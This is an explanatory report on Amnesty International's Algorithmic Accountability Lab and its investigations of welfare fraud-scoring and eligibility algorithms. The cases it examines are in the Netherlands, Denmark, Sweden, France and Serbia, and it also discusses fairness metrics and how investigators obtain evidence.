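# Amnesty Tech's Algorithmic Accountability Lab and its investigations of welfare algorithms

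## The Lab, its staff and the Dutch childcare benefits report

The Algorithmic Accountability Lab is a small team at Amnesty International that investigates how governments use automated systems and campaigns against the uses it finds harmful. Much of its work concerns welfare, where these systems help officials decide who gets benefits and which claimants to investigate. The Lab is part of Amnesty Tech, Amnesty's programme on technology and human rights, whose other teams work on spyware and large internet platforms. On the programme's web page, Amnesty describes the Lab as a global team of data scientists, human rights researchers and specialists in economic and social rights. Amnesty's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025) is a guide for outsiders who want to do similar work.

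### Origins, staff and money

*The Journey of Amnesty Tech* (Baker, 2022) traces the programme to 2012, when Amnesty hired Tanya O'Carroll as its first project officer for technology, and to Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance a year later, which helped convince senior managers that they needed a dedicated team. By the summer of 2020, Amnesty Tech had 15 people in seven countries. Its managers had learnt by then to pair each technologist they hired with someone from a more conventional background, such as a lawyer or a human rights researcher, because technologists found Amnesty's bureaucracy difficult. The Lab also combines technologists with people from more conventional backgrounds.

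The Lab's exact founding date is uncertain, but it began between the second half of 2020 and 2023. Baker does not include it among the research teams for 2020, which were Disrupting Surveillance, the Security Lab and a team on AI and big data. The podcast listing *Protecting Society From AI Harms*, on Chartable, names Damini Satija as the Lab's head and describes a colleague's book as forthcoming in 2023. Satija, who had advised the British government on data and AI policy, joined Amnesty to set the Lab up, according to the biography on ACLU's *Damini Satija* page. Anna Bacciarelli had earlier started Amnesty's global programme on AI and algorithmic accountability, according to Human Rights Watch's *Anna Bacciarelli* page.

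Satija later became interim director of Amnesty Tech, when the programme had grown to 30 people. By December 2025 she was programme director, the title Amnesty International (2025) used when it launched the toolkit. Likhita Banerji took over the Lab. The speaker page *Likhita Banerji* for re:publica, a Berlin conference on digital society, lists her as its head in May 2024, but it is unclear whether she still held the post at the end of 2026. The Lab had seven people around the time of the handover, judging by a biography of Satija that Amnesty International USA put online around 2024.

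David Nolan, a co-author of the Lab's Danish investigation, is a senior investigative researcher, according to Common Dreams' *David Nolan* page. re:publica described a Lab member with the same title as a data scientist who uses empirical methods to study systems run by public agencies and technology companies. Hellen Mukiri-Smith is another of the Lab's main researchers.

Amnesty as a whole is funded mainly by membership fees and individual donations, but Amnesty Tech started with a promise not to draw on the central budget. Amnesty's German section paid for three early posts, and foundations later provided grants. The Ford Foundation gave the programme $400,000 for the two years from May 2020. A second Ford grant, of $550,000, ran to May 2024, and in April 2024 the foundation approved another $650,000, to last until May 2026. Luminate, another philanthropic funder, lists $350,000 over 34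 months from 2024 on its *Amnesty International* page. All four grants went to Amnesty Tech with no mention of the Lab, so they don't show what the Lab itself costs.

### Two kinds of welfare algorithm

In this report, a welfare algorithm is any automated procedure that helps decide who receives a benefit or who is investigated over one. The Lab has studied two kinds, which fail in different ways.

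A fraud-scoring system ranks or flags claimants by their estimated likelihood of fraud or error, so that the agency can choose whom to check. This is a form of risk profiling. Critics usually complain that it picks the wrong people, or picks them for the wrong reasons. An eligibility system combines official records to decide, or help decide, whether someone qualifies. It might stop a payment because a vehicle register still lists a car that the claimant sold years ago. Problems with eligibility systems tend to come from the records and how the system combines them.

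Two terms recur in arguments about the Lab and the Dutch report. A false positive is a person whom a system flags but who has done nothing wrong. Fortune (2024) reported Amnesty's finding that 90 per cent of the cases opened because of one Danish model did not involve fraud. A proxy is an input that looks neutral but tracks a protected trait, as a postcode can track ethnicity. An earlier Dutch fraud-detection system, which a court in The Hague struck down in 2020, ran only in designated "problem neighbourhoods", so it risked singling out poor people and immigrants without checking who was poor or an immigrant.

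Direct discrimination means treating groups differently by explicit rule, for instance by adding points to the score of every foreign claimant. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that appears neutral but disproportionately disadvantages one group. For example, if an agency selected every family with four or more children for extra checks, the rule would not mention ethnicity, but ethnic groups that tend to have large families would be checked more often.

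### "Xenophobic Machines"

The Dutch case involved direct discrimination. In October 2021 Amnesty published *Xenophobic Machines*, a study of the fraud-scoring system that the Dutch tax authority used on parents who claimed childcare benefit.

The Lab probably did not write *Xenophobic Machines*, and may not yet have existed at the time. The report lists no authors, but the evidence points to Amnesty's Dutch section. That section kept the government's letters in its archive, and a stray link in the report's footnotes leads to a folder of drafts filed under human rights in the Netherlands. Merel Koning and Tamilla Abdul-Aliyeva, two Amnesty policy staff, presented the report to European digital rights groups in *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines*, and DutchNews.nl (2021) quoted Koning at the launch.

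*Xenophobic Machines* is a desk study based on a July 2020 investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority, papers that parliament and ministers released after the scandal broke, and records of debates. Amnesty says in its question-and-answer sheet, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), that it interviewed no victims and analysed no individual files. It added a human rights analysis to the known facts and put this analysis to the Dutch prime minister in two letters before publication.

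The benefit works as follows. The state reimburses part of what parents pay for registered childcare, from 33.3 per cent for families on high incomes up to 96 per cent for those on low ones. It pays in advance and settles the account afterwards, so some families always end up owing money back. From 2013 the tax authority ran applications and renewals through what it called the risk classification model. The developers had built it by comparing past applications that were correct with past applications that were not, and from the comparison they drew several dozen risk factors, each with a weight. An application that met a factor received that factor's points, and the risk score was the total:

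score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where x is 1 if the application meets the factor and 0 if it does not, and w is the number of points. The more a new application resembled old ones on record as inaccurate, the higher it scored. The model also had a self-learning element, meaning that it could adjust itself with experience without a programmer writing the change.

The tax authority approved low-scoring applications automatically. It sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for manual review and immediately suspended those families' payments. The official saw the high score but received no explanation for it. Parents did not know that a model had selected them. European data protection law did little to help, because it gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of a decision only where the decision is fully automated. That right therefore covered parents whose applications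 were approved automatically, but not those sent for manual review, who needed the explanation.

One of the factors was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and a "no" raised the score. Entitlement depended on lawful residence and on working or studying, not on citizenship, so two families equally entitled to the benefit could receive different scores. Amnesty's account of the scoring does not give the number of points a "no" added.

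The government contested the analysis, arguing that having a citizenship field is not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. This is unconvincing, because sorting people by whether they are Dutch is sorting them by nationality, even if the model treats all foreigners alike. The government also pointed out that the Data Protection Authority had not found officials ending benefits because of nationality. Amnesty replied that it had never claimed this. It objected to an earlier step, at which the model made non-Dutch parents more likely to be inspected.

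The government's other objection has more merit: Amnesty had called the system racial profiling, but the model processed no data on race or ethnicity. The Data Protection Authority had found discrimination by nationality but did not extend that finding to ethnicity, reasoning that nationality is not generally a direct indication of ethnicity. In response, Amnesty cites European case law that counts common nationality among the marks of an ethnic group. Still, a yes/no field for Dutch citizenship does not distinguish a German engineer from a Ghanaian nurse, and it misses Dutch citizens from ethnic minorities. The finding on nationality is secure, but the finding on ethnicity relies more heavily on what officials did by hand, outside the model.

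### What happened to the families

An official who reviewed a flagged file could label the parent a fraudster, however small the mistake. The tax authority could reclaim everything it had paid and stop all future benefit over a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own contribution.

In a hypothetical case, a poor family with childcare costs of €20,000 and a 96 per cent reimbursement would receive €19,200 and pay the remaining €800. If it paid €100 too little of its share, it could owe the state the full €19,200. A rich family with the same costs and shortfall would owe about €6,700.

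Further rules made things worse for the poorest parents. If a parent with the fraud label had received more than €10,000 in a year, or had to repay more than €3,000, the tax authority added by default a finding of "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which nobody verified. The finding barred the parent from repaying in instalments. The authority had adopted the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly. It also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough money to cover its costs, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as it could whether or not the accusations were right. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer.

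Families went into debt. Some lost their homes, and others broke up under the strain. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded that the injustice was unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the following month. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims.

### How much of the harm the model explains

Amnesty's public messages are inconsistent about how much of the harm came from racial profiling. The press release, *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021), presents the false accusations against tens of thousands of parents as the result of racial profiling in the model's design. The report, by contrast, calls the model a small but important part of the scandal and does not attribute all the harm to discrimination. Amnesty qualifies the claim further in its question-and-answer sheet, which says that risk profiling was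 one error among many, that white Dutch parents were also victims, and that nobody knows how many people the model selected.

How the tax authority chose people to investigate is a separate matter from how it then treated them. It chose some using the model, but staff also searched by hand, and some of their methods were cruder than the model's scoring. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Even if every person in the original alert deserved suspicion, more than 97 per cent of those investigated were selected because of their nationality. Officials could do this with a database query, without a learning algorithm. Other staff described families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest".

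The repayment rule then applied to everyone, however the authority had found them. If the Netherlands had kept the rule but never built the model, a parent whom an official picked out by hand and who had forgotten a signature would still have lost the whole benefit. If it had kept the model but dropped the rule, a flagged parent would have faced a suspended payment and a demand for documents, then a correction in proportion to the mistake. Parents would not have owed tens of thousands of euros over a missing signature. A suspension can still hurt a poor family badly, however, and the system would still have been discriminatory if citizenship helped to put the parent on the list.

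The rule therefore accounts for most of the size of the harm, and the model for some unknown part of its distribution. The cabinet admitted in 2021 that parents with foreign or dual nationality were more likely to be investigated, but it did not distinguish between selections made by the model and those made by staff. This does not defeat Amnesty's legal argument, which concerns unequal treatment in the selection itself and does not depend on anyone having lost money. But the Dutch scandal is weaker evidence of what fraud-scoring does by itself than its reputation suggests.

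### What Amnesty demanded

Amnesty demanded that the Dutch government compensate parents specifically for the discrimination, on top of the existing scheme, and ratify Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty, which entitles people to know the reasoning behind the processing of their data. Its other demands were addressed to all states, including the Netherlands. It wanted them to outlaw the use of nationality, ethnicity or proxies for them in scoring people as possible fraud suspects. It also wanted them to keep "black box" systems, whose workings are hidden even from their users, out of high-risk areas such as benefit fraud detection, and to ban self-learning algorithms from public-sector decisions that affect people's rights. Amnesty also called for a public register of government algorithms, binding human rights assessments before and during use, an independent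 supervisor with real powers, and explanations for everyone affected, whether or not a human had taken part in the decision.

These conditions are demanding, but they would still allow a fraud-scoring system that met them. By June 2026, Amnesty had gone further and was asking for a ban on the practice itself, as Computer Weekly reported in *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026).

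### What the Dutch state did afterwards

The government initially conceded little on the use of nationality. In January 2021, Prime Minister Mark Rutte told parliament that he was willing in principle to drop nationality from risk profiles, "unless there is an objective justification". In December 2021, the data protection regulator fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory handling of data on claimants' dual nationality. In May 2026, a commission urged a halt to data-driven profiling for fraud, citing the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

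The state acted sooner on compensation, promising at least €30,000 around the start of 2021 to every parent it had wrongly accused. But the scheme did not cover discrimination by the model. Parents could claim for discrimination only if an official had also discriminated against them in handling their case.

Nearly six years later, the work is unfinished. The government had completed almost all the full assessments of parents' cases before 2026 and had since opened a new route for claims above the basic sum, according to its half-yearly progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026, copy on 1848.nl). Another route, through a foundation that Princess Laurentien set up, is running late. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen* (2026) put the foundation's pace in September at about 300 claims a month, but it needs at least 675 to make every entitled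 parent an offer by the end of 2027. Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) describes a bill that the cabinet sent parliament in October to clarify the steps, deadlines and support available.

Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie* (2026) relayed an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said that the scheme had also compensated at least 20,000 parents whom the finance ministry wrongly recognised as victims. At €30,000 or more each, they received at least €600 million, which the ministry will not reclaim. According to NRC, senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and the error delayed help for real victims. These wrongful payments are also a reason not to treat the number of compensated parents as a count of those the tax authority wronged, let alone those the model flagged.

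The government had promised to review the files of all affected children whom the authorities had taken into care, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the review was on hold. In a ruling published on 25 November 2026, the district court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. On 3 December, in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, the members of parliament Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) questioned the government about the ruling.

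### Amnesty's other work on automated systems

Outside welfare, several parts of Amnesty work on automated systems. Before the Lab existed, Amnesty and the digital rights group Access Now wrote the Toronto Declaration (2018), on equality and machine learning. Amnesty's 2020 report on predictive policing in the Dutch city of Roermond, which Vice noted drew mainly on public information requests, also predates the Lab. Ban the Scan, the campaign against facial recognition, belongs to the Lab. Amnesty International's *Consultant- Ban the Scan (4139)*, a 2025 job notice, calls it a flagship initiative. The national section, Amnesty International UK, which has its own policy staff for such systems, produced "Automated Racism" (2025), on predictive policing in Britain. A separate Big Tech Accountability Team covers platforms, according to Amnesty International's *Investigative Researcher on Technology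 and Human Rights* (2023). Rasha Abdul-Rahim led the work on autonomous weapons, according to GISWatch's *Rasha Abdul-Rahim* page. The AI-generated images of Colombian protests that Amnesty posted and then withdrew in 2023 were publicity material, not research.

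## How fraud-scoring systems are investigated: Denmark, Sweden and France

*Xenophobic Machines* drew on documents that were already public. For most welfare algorithms, no such documents are available, so researchers have to obtain the evidence themselves. Amnesty International's December 2025 toolkit describes four steps for doing this: deciding whether a case is viable, approaching the agency, filing freedom of information requests (legal demands that a public body release documents or data it holds), and testing the material received. The Lab learnt much of this in Denmark, where it completed the first three steps but got too little material for the fourth.

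### Choosing Denmark and asking for evidence

Amnesty International's *Coded Injustice* (2024) examines Udbetaling Danmark ("Pay Out Denmark"), the authority that pays pensions, child benefits, maternity pay and other benefits to about 2.4 million people. The authority has no employees of its own. A pension company, ATP, supplies the staff and builds the fraud models. These models score people who already receive a benefit, and those with the highest scores go on a list for investigators at the authority or in the municipalities. By 2019 the authority reportedly had about 60 algorithms. Investigators also get cases from other sources, including tip-offs from neighbours and the police.

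Amnesty recommends judging whether a case is viable by asking if it raises serious human rights concerns, if documents, code or data might be obtainable, and if local partners want the work and can share it. It also recommends considering whether the findings could influence an upcoming law and who will keep up the pressure after publication. Denmark looked promising. Amnesty's Danish section joined the project, and Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigates welfare algorithms across Europe, passed on documents about the fraud models.

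The work ran from May 2022 to April 2024. In the first stage, which took about a year, the Lab read earlier studies and held nine meetings with academics, journalists and community leaders. The second, from September 2023 to January 2024, consisted of 34 interviews and two focus groups. The interviewees included officials, politicians, academics and people on benefits. Few claimants were willing to describe being investigated, because they feared reprisals. The Lab also sent nine information requests to seven public bodies. *How We Did It*, the Lab's account for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, treats these requests as a third stage.

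The Lab also approached the agency directly, as the toolkit now recommends. Officials and data scientists gave two interviews, and in January 2024 the Lab proposed auditing the models jointly with the agency. The agency refused on 2 February. The Lab then filed a formal request for documents and statistics and received redacted papers on four models.

The agency refused to release code or data because the data was sensitive and knowledge of the models would help fraudsters evade them. The Lab had also asked for a demographic breakdown of the people the models flagged. The agency replied that it did not hold the demographic data and that it continually overwrote its records of high-risk cases. Amnesty International concedes that deleting such records protects privacy, but it had asked only for aggregate statistics. Without a history of whom it flagged, the agency also can't check its own models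 later.

### What the Danish models take in

"Really Single" covers people who receive extra child allowance or a pension supplement because they live without a partner. Its inputs include income, marital history, length of stay in the area and the country, and a housing score based on the size of the home and the number of rooms. The model is an isolation forest, a method for finding outliers. It repeatedly splits the records on different inputs, and a record that ends up alone after only a few splits counts as unusual. Amnesty describes the model as unsupervised in one chapter and supervised in another. An isolation forest is normally unsupervised, which means it doesn't learn from labelled examples of fraud, so a high score shows only that a claimant's circumstances are rare.

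The redactions removed the weights of the inputs, but the papers included a chart of SHAP values, which estimate how far each input moved a person's score from the average. Together, these values show which inputs matter most. The housing score and a measure of "atypical" residence appear to have a large influence. Income has a smaller but noticeable influence, and the agency explains in its papers that it helps to find people who earn too little to be living on their own income.

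Amnesty objects that "atypical" means atypical for the Danish majority. It cites a 2022 study by Anika Liversage and Mikkel Rytter, which found that 3 per cent of older majority Danes lived in extended families, compared with 22 per cent of older people from Turkey and 41 per cent of those from Pakistan. Disabled people may also live in unusual arrangements. One man told a focus group that his municipality had sent him a letter questioning his marriage of 46 years because his wife had moved to a nursing home. Amnesty does not link the letter to a particular model.

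This would be indirect discrimination, and the mechanism is plausible. But as Amnesty notes, an outlier model may also flag someone who lives alone in a large house, and such people may well belong to the Danish majority. The chart can't show which effect is bigger because it ranks inputs rather than counting the people flagged.

"Model Abroad" is used to find people who have moved abroad and kept their benefits. It estimates the strength of each person's ties to other countries from citizenship, border crossings, property, bank accounts and other inputs. The agency then focuses on people with medium or strong ties outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) and selects those with the most unusual living conditions. Amnesty calls this direct discrimination because citizenship is an input.

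The agency answered that ties to Denmark outweigh ties abroad, that it follows up only on people with weak or no ties to Denmark, and that citizenship alone counts as a weak foreign tie at most. The model is therefore milder than one that flags all foreigners, but the objection still stands. If citizenship has any weight, a pensioner with Turkish citizenship scores higher than one without it who has the same flat and bank account in Turkey, and near the threshold that difference could decide who is investigated.

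An official defended the difference by arguing that foreign pensioners have more reason to move home. Amnesty replied that checking tax residence would be simpler and less intrusive. However, someone who hides a move abroad might also keep a Danish tax residence.

The other two models cover sick pay and maternity pay. Heavy redaction hides the sick pay model's inputs. The agency trained the maternity pay model, which looks for fictitious jobs, on only 25 to 30 known cases, all from 2016. If investigators checked low earners more often at that time, the model could have learnt to flag them more often too.

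### The agency's reply and the missing outcomes

The agency rejected the finding that its models have built-in discriminatory structures but did not explain why. It also stressed that a caseworker reviews every case before anything happens to the claimant. It denied Amnesty's claim that the system is a form of social scoring, which EU law bans.

The agency did disclose that 54 per cent of the "Really Single" cases its control unit opened in 2023 turned out to be legitimate. It is unclear how this figure fits with the 90 per cent that Fortune reported for one Danish model. Amnesty responded that the agency must ensure that false positives do not occur, but no selection method can guarantee that, and Amnesty itself writes that no such model is likely to be fully accurate.

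The 46 per cent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often random checks of single claimants find errors. The model would be a powerful tool if that rate were 5 per cent, but nearly useless if it were 40 per cent. The figure is also not broken down by group. The agency acknowledges in its guidelines that there is no fixed boundary between single and cohabiting, so the count of errors depends partly on caseworkers' judgement.

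The Danish evidence therefore shows what the designers chose to measure, including citizenship, and that the agency could not or would not show how its models treat different groups. It does not show whether the models flag migrants or disabled people more often than others, or are wrong about them more often. Testing either claim would require records of whom a system flagged and what the later check found.

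### Three tests of fairness

With outcome data, researchers can compare groups in several ways. Amnesty International defines three tests in the toolkit:

- **Equal flag rates** (demographic parity): the system flags the same share of each group.
- **Equal precision** (predictive parity): among the people flagged, the same share of each group really has an error.
- **Equal false positive rates**: among the people with no error, the system flags the same share of each group.

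A constructed example shows how these can conflict. Two groups have 1,000 claimants each, and errors are twice as common in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Claimants with errors | 100 | 50 |
| Flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Rightly flagged | 40 | 20 |
| Flag rate | 10% | 5% |
| Precision | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 60 ÷ 900 = 6.7% | 30 ÷ 950 = 3.2% |

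The system passes the precision test and fails the other two. An official could say that a flag means the same thing in both groups and that the checks go where the errors are. A claimant in group A who has done everything right could answer that she is twice as likely to be investigated needlessly as her counterpart in group B, because of what other people in her group did.

Better programming would not remove the conflict. The Danish agency said that it tries to equalise the true positive rate, the share of real errors that a model catches. In the example this is 40 per cent for both groups, so the system would pass that test as well. The measures are connected by a formula, in which b is the share of the group with errors:

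false positive rate = true positive rate × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × b ÷ (1 − b)

If two groups have the same true positive rate and the same precision but different rates of actual fraud, their false positive rates must also differ, unless the system falsely flags nobody or catches no fraud. It is also hard to see how the Danish agency could compare true positive rates across demographic groups if, as it told the Lab, it held no demographic data.

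The choice between the tests is therefore partly moral and legal. American journalists at ProPublica and the maker of COMPAS, a system for predicting reoffending, had much the same dispute in 2016. Amnesty warns in the toolkit that discrimination may remain even when a system passes a test. It has since become more sceptical, and *Automating Suspicion* (2026) argues that algorithmic fairness "only gives the illusion of clarity".

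### The Swedish test

Journalists, not the Lab, carried out the statistical tests of the Swedish and French systems that Amnesty cites. Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published the Swedish analysis in November 2024. The Lab's David Nolan was one of eight outside experts who reviewed parts of it.

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency had refused the journalists' requests for three years. At one point it told them that information it had already published in its annual reports was confidential. But an independent inspectorate had studied one of the agency's models in 2018, and it released the data behind its study. Amnesty International USA noted that the test was possible only because the inspectorate had obtained the data first.

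The model scored parents who claimed a benefit for staying at home with a sick child. The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017 and their results. The model had chosen 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random. The random cases were essential because they show how often each group makes mistakes when the model hasn't selected whom to check. Lighthouse Reports used them to estimate the make-up of all 977,730 applicants, then calculated how the model treated each group. The table gives the first group's figure divided by the second's.

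| Groups compared | Flag rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women / men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign / Swedish background | nearly 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree / degree | 3.31 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below / above median income | 2.97 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The results are clearest for women, for whom the model failed all three tests. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, but the model flagged them more often and was wrong about them more often. The results were mixed for people with a foreign background. Those who had made no mistake were 2.4 times as likely to be flagged as their Swedish counterparts, but flags on people with a foreign background were more likely to be correct.

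In Sweden, different error rates cannot explain the whole gap in flag rates between groups. Lighthouse Reports compared each group's share of the flags with its share of the mistakes in the random sample, and all four disadvantaged groups had a larger share of the flags than of the mistakes. In the constructed example the two shares match, since group A has two-thirds of both, so its higher error rate accounts for its higher flag rate.

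These are ratios between small numbers, since the model selected only about 0.5 per cent of applicants. The data is also old, and it came in separate tables for each characteristic, so nobody could test how the model treated combined groups such as women with a foreign background. The journalists could not see the model's inputs, so they could measure the disparities but not trace their cause.

They also ran the data through the agency's own fairness procedure, and the model passed. A group fails the first step if its share of the flagged cases has doubled or halved compared with its share of the random sample, or has moved by more than 30 percentage points. A model could therefore select nearly four times as many women as men and still pass this step. Only people with degrees failed the first step, because their share had halved, but they passed the second, which is a version of the precision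 test.

The agency did not dispute the journalists' findings or design. It argued that people wrongly selected for investigation are not disadvantaged, because a human investigator makes the final decision. This argument is weak, since an investigation can be intrusive and delay money that a family needs. The agency also argued that its models are more accurate than random checks. That may be true, but a model can be more accurate overall and still make most of its mistakes about one group. The agency later suspended the model after the data protection regulator intervened, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*.

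The data recorded mistakes whether or not they were intentional. In its public estimates, the agency counted an application as fraudulent if it contained two or more wrongly paid days, without investigating intent. Under that rule, nearly a quarter of the faulty applications counted as fraud. With a threshold of four days, the figure would have been just over 6 per cent.

### The French test

In France, by contrast, the journalists had model code but no data on outcomes by group. The family benefits agency, CNAF, scores more than 13 million households, and high scores lead to nearly seven in ten of its most intrusive checks. Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition* reports that investigators may count toothbrushes during these checks to work out how many people live in a home. After two campaign groups won a ruling on access to the code, Le Monde obtained it for three successive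 models. The newspaper analysed the models with Lighthouse Reports and published the results in December 2023.

They concentrated on the model in use from 2014 to 2020, the latest one without redactions, and set out their method in Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France’s Mass Profiling Machine*. The model has 33 variables. As in the Dutch model, the score starts as a sum of points, though here some answers subtract them. A standard formula then turns this raw score into a risk score between 0 and 1:

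risk score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−raw score))

A raw score of zero gave a risk of 0.5. Low income, disability benefits and a recent divorce or other family change all raised the score, while a high income lowered it sharply. Some effects looked arbitrary. A claimant who had last emailed the agency three or four months earlier scored higher than one who had written more recently or longer ago, and this alone could push a score of 0.52 into the range that risked an investigation.

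The journalists then invented profiles of claimants. They fixed a few traits for each, such as having children and a low income, and varied everything else to find the lowest and highest possible scores. A family with a stable income averaged 0.33, while a person who worked and received disability benefits averaged 0.66, above the approximate cutoff of 0.6. Amnesty International says in the toolkit that the researchers also ran public demographic data through the reconstructed model, but Lighthouse Reports' published method describes only the profiles.

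This is strong evidence about the design, because anyone with the code can verify that receiving disability benefits adds points, but it is weaker evidence about real claimants. The averages treat every raw score between the lowest and the highest as equally likely, even though some traits tend to occur together. A parent with a teenager, for example, gains points for the child but probably loses points for being over 34. The journalists acknowledged this problem and found one independent check, CNAF's own figures for 2015, which show that single-parent families faced more than twice as many investigations as their share of claimants would predict.

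They also could not calculate false positive rates for any group, because CNAF released only totals for its newer model. That model had led to more than 700,000 investigations since 2019. About 35 per cent ended with the household repaying money, and 17 per cent found that the agency owed the household. CNAF cited these underpayments in the model's defence, but the rate of overpayments found is a stronger point in its favour. Only about 15 per cent of random checks in 2016 and 2017 found that the household owed money, so the model seems to find overpayments more than twice as often as random selection does, although the two figures come from different periods.

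CNAF said that it used the variables without discriminatory intent and that statistics supported their use, but it gave no statistical evidence. Its director told Le Monde that the agency had never audited any of its models for bias. Amnesty did no testing of its own, and it stated in *France* (2024) that it had not investigated specific cases of people whom the system flagged. Associations took the dispute to court, and Amnesty International (2024) published their complaint against CNAF.

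## How automated eligibility checks are investigated: Serbia, India and Britain

Claimants can often tell whether the official record behind an eligibility decision is right, whereas a Danish pensioner can't tell whether an outlier model put her on a list. A Serbian father who loses his benefit because he is recorded as owning two cars, for example, knows whether he owns them and may have papers to prove it. Researchers therefore start with people who have lost a benefit, or struggle to claim one, and work back through decision letters, official records and caseworkers' accounts. They then compare what happened with the law on social security and equal treatment. Statistical fairness tests could show that one group loses benefits more often, but not why a particular family's payment stopped.

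### Finding witnesses and tracing a loss

Amnesty International advises outside researchers to ask local organisations what they need, avoid repeating their work, and let them lead where they have the capacity. In Serbia, the A11 Initiative, which gives free legal aid to people on benefits, and other local groups asked Amnesty to help investigate the effects of the Social Card law. The law took effect in March 2022 and introduced automated checks on people who receive social assistance. Amnesty and seven other organisations also submitted a legal opinion to Serbia's Constitutional Court supporting A11's challenge to the law.

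The research for Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023) ran from November 2022 to September 2023 and included three visits to Serbia. The researchers interviewed 21 people who had lost social assistance since the law took effect. Fifteen were Roma, and seven were disabled people or carers. The researchers explained how they would use the interviews, obtained written consent and did not pay the interviewees. They changed names and sometimes places. The toolkit advises interviewers to adapt their questions and look after the witness's safety and their own, because many witnesses have experienced trauma.

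The researchers also spoke to four social workers, eight government officials and eight people from civil society organisations. The ministry refused to release full documentation on the system, so the researchers reconstructed how it worked from tender documents, training materials, a World Bank loan agreement and the ministry's letters. They also read the case files of five people who had appealed. They could often trace a loss of benefits from the reason a social worker gave to the record behind it, then to the office that held the record.

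This method can prove that a type of error occurs and show how it happens, but not how often. Everyone in the sample had lost assistance, so Amnesty had no comparison with people the system treated correctly. At least five of the 21 had help from a legal or aid group, and people with a strong case are more likely to seek such help. A review of randomly chosen flagged cases would give an error rate. Amnesty called for a review of flagged cases, but the ministry had not released even a count of the people it removed after a flag.

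The testimony also has small inconsistencies. Bogdan, a father of four, lost his assistance over money in a bank account that he said did not exist. The sum is 90,000 dinars in one chapter and 95,000 in another. Such errors don't affect the explanation of how the system fails, but they are a reason to give more weight to cases supported by documents.

### Serbia: the Social Card registry

The Social Card registry gathers data on applicants, recipients and some of their relatives from the interior ministry, the tax administration, the pension fund, the employment service and the housing records. It periodically checks this data against the eligibility rules and, if they conflict, sends a social worker a notification marked red, yellow or green by urgency. The social worker investigates and decides, but the law makes the registry the authoritative source. A claimant who disputes a record has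 to get it corrected at the office that created it.

Serbia's income and property limits for social assistance are low. In late 2023, the benefit was about 11,445 dinars (€97) a month per person, and anyone with a higher income did not qualify. People with movable property worth more than six times that amount, or roughly €580, did not qualify either. On paper, a car or two can easily put a family over the property limit.

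Many Roma families earn a little by buying old cars and selling them for scrap. The dealers often avoid tax by not transferring the title, so the seller remains the registered owner. Dinko lived in Belgrade with his wife, five children and parents. In spring 2023 the family lost its assistance payments because the registry showed two cars in his father's name. His father had registered them in 2013 and 2016, but the family had sold them for scrap years before the payments stopped. With help from a local organisation, Dinko collected papers from the municipality and the police, and the social work centre restored the payments. By then the family had gone months without assistance or access to the soup kitchen.

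One social worker told Amnesty that before the registry existed, her colleagues knew that a very poor person with several registered cars had probably scrapped them. The ministry says that social workers still decide independently, but some social workers told Amnesty that they had no technical means of overriding a notification. Others feared being punished for overriding one, because the ministry could now monitor their work. These accounts come from only a few social workers, but most of the claimants interviewed had heard social workers blame "the new system".

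Other errors concerned income. Jelena, a single mother, had worked for four days and earned 6,000 dinars, but the tax data showed 150,000. She brought proof from the state register of insured earnings and still lost her assistance. Mirjana lost hers after her daughter died, because the registry flagged a charity's 20,000-dinar payment towards the funeral as income. Her second appeal succeeded in November 2023. The ministry disputed most of the facts of Mirjana's case and blamed a social worker's mistake. Amnesty, which had her complete file, stood by its account. Even if the ministry is right, the independent judgement of social workers, which it relies on as a safeguard, failed in her case.

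The ministry also maintained that it had recorded no mistakes in the source data and that the income data was "100% accurate", but the tax administration confirmed to another claimant, Brane, that it had recorded money in his name by mistake.

Some families lost assistance because of accurate records. In an informal settlement in Kraljevo, more than a hundred families lost it because the system detected their earnings from selling scrap and other recyclable material. The registry enforced an old rule that social workers had often overlooked. These families needed a higher income limit or an exemption for small and irregular earnings, not better data.

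Amnesty also argues that the registry mainly tracks changes that reduce payments. One household in Kraljevo had its assistance fixed for nine months based on its earnings in a single month, although its income from scrap varied. Once a family loses assistance, the registry stops processing its data, so a later fall in income goes unnoticed until the family reapplies. The ministry replied that processing the data without a request would breach data protection law. It also reported that, in the first year, the system notified people in 106,838 cases that they could claim something more. This is strong evidence that the registry can help claimants, but the people it helps in this way are already in the system.

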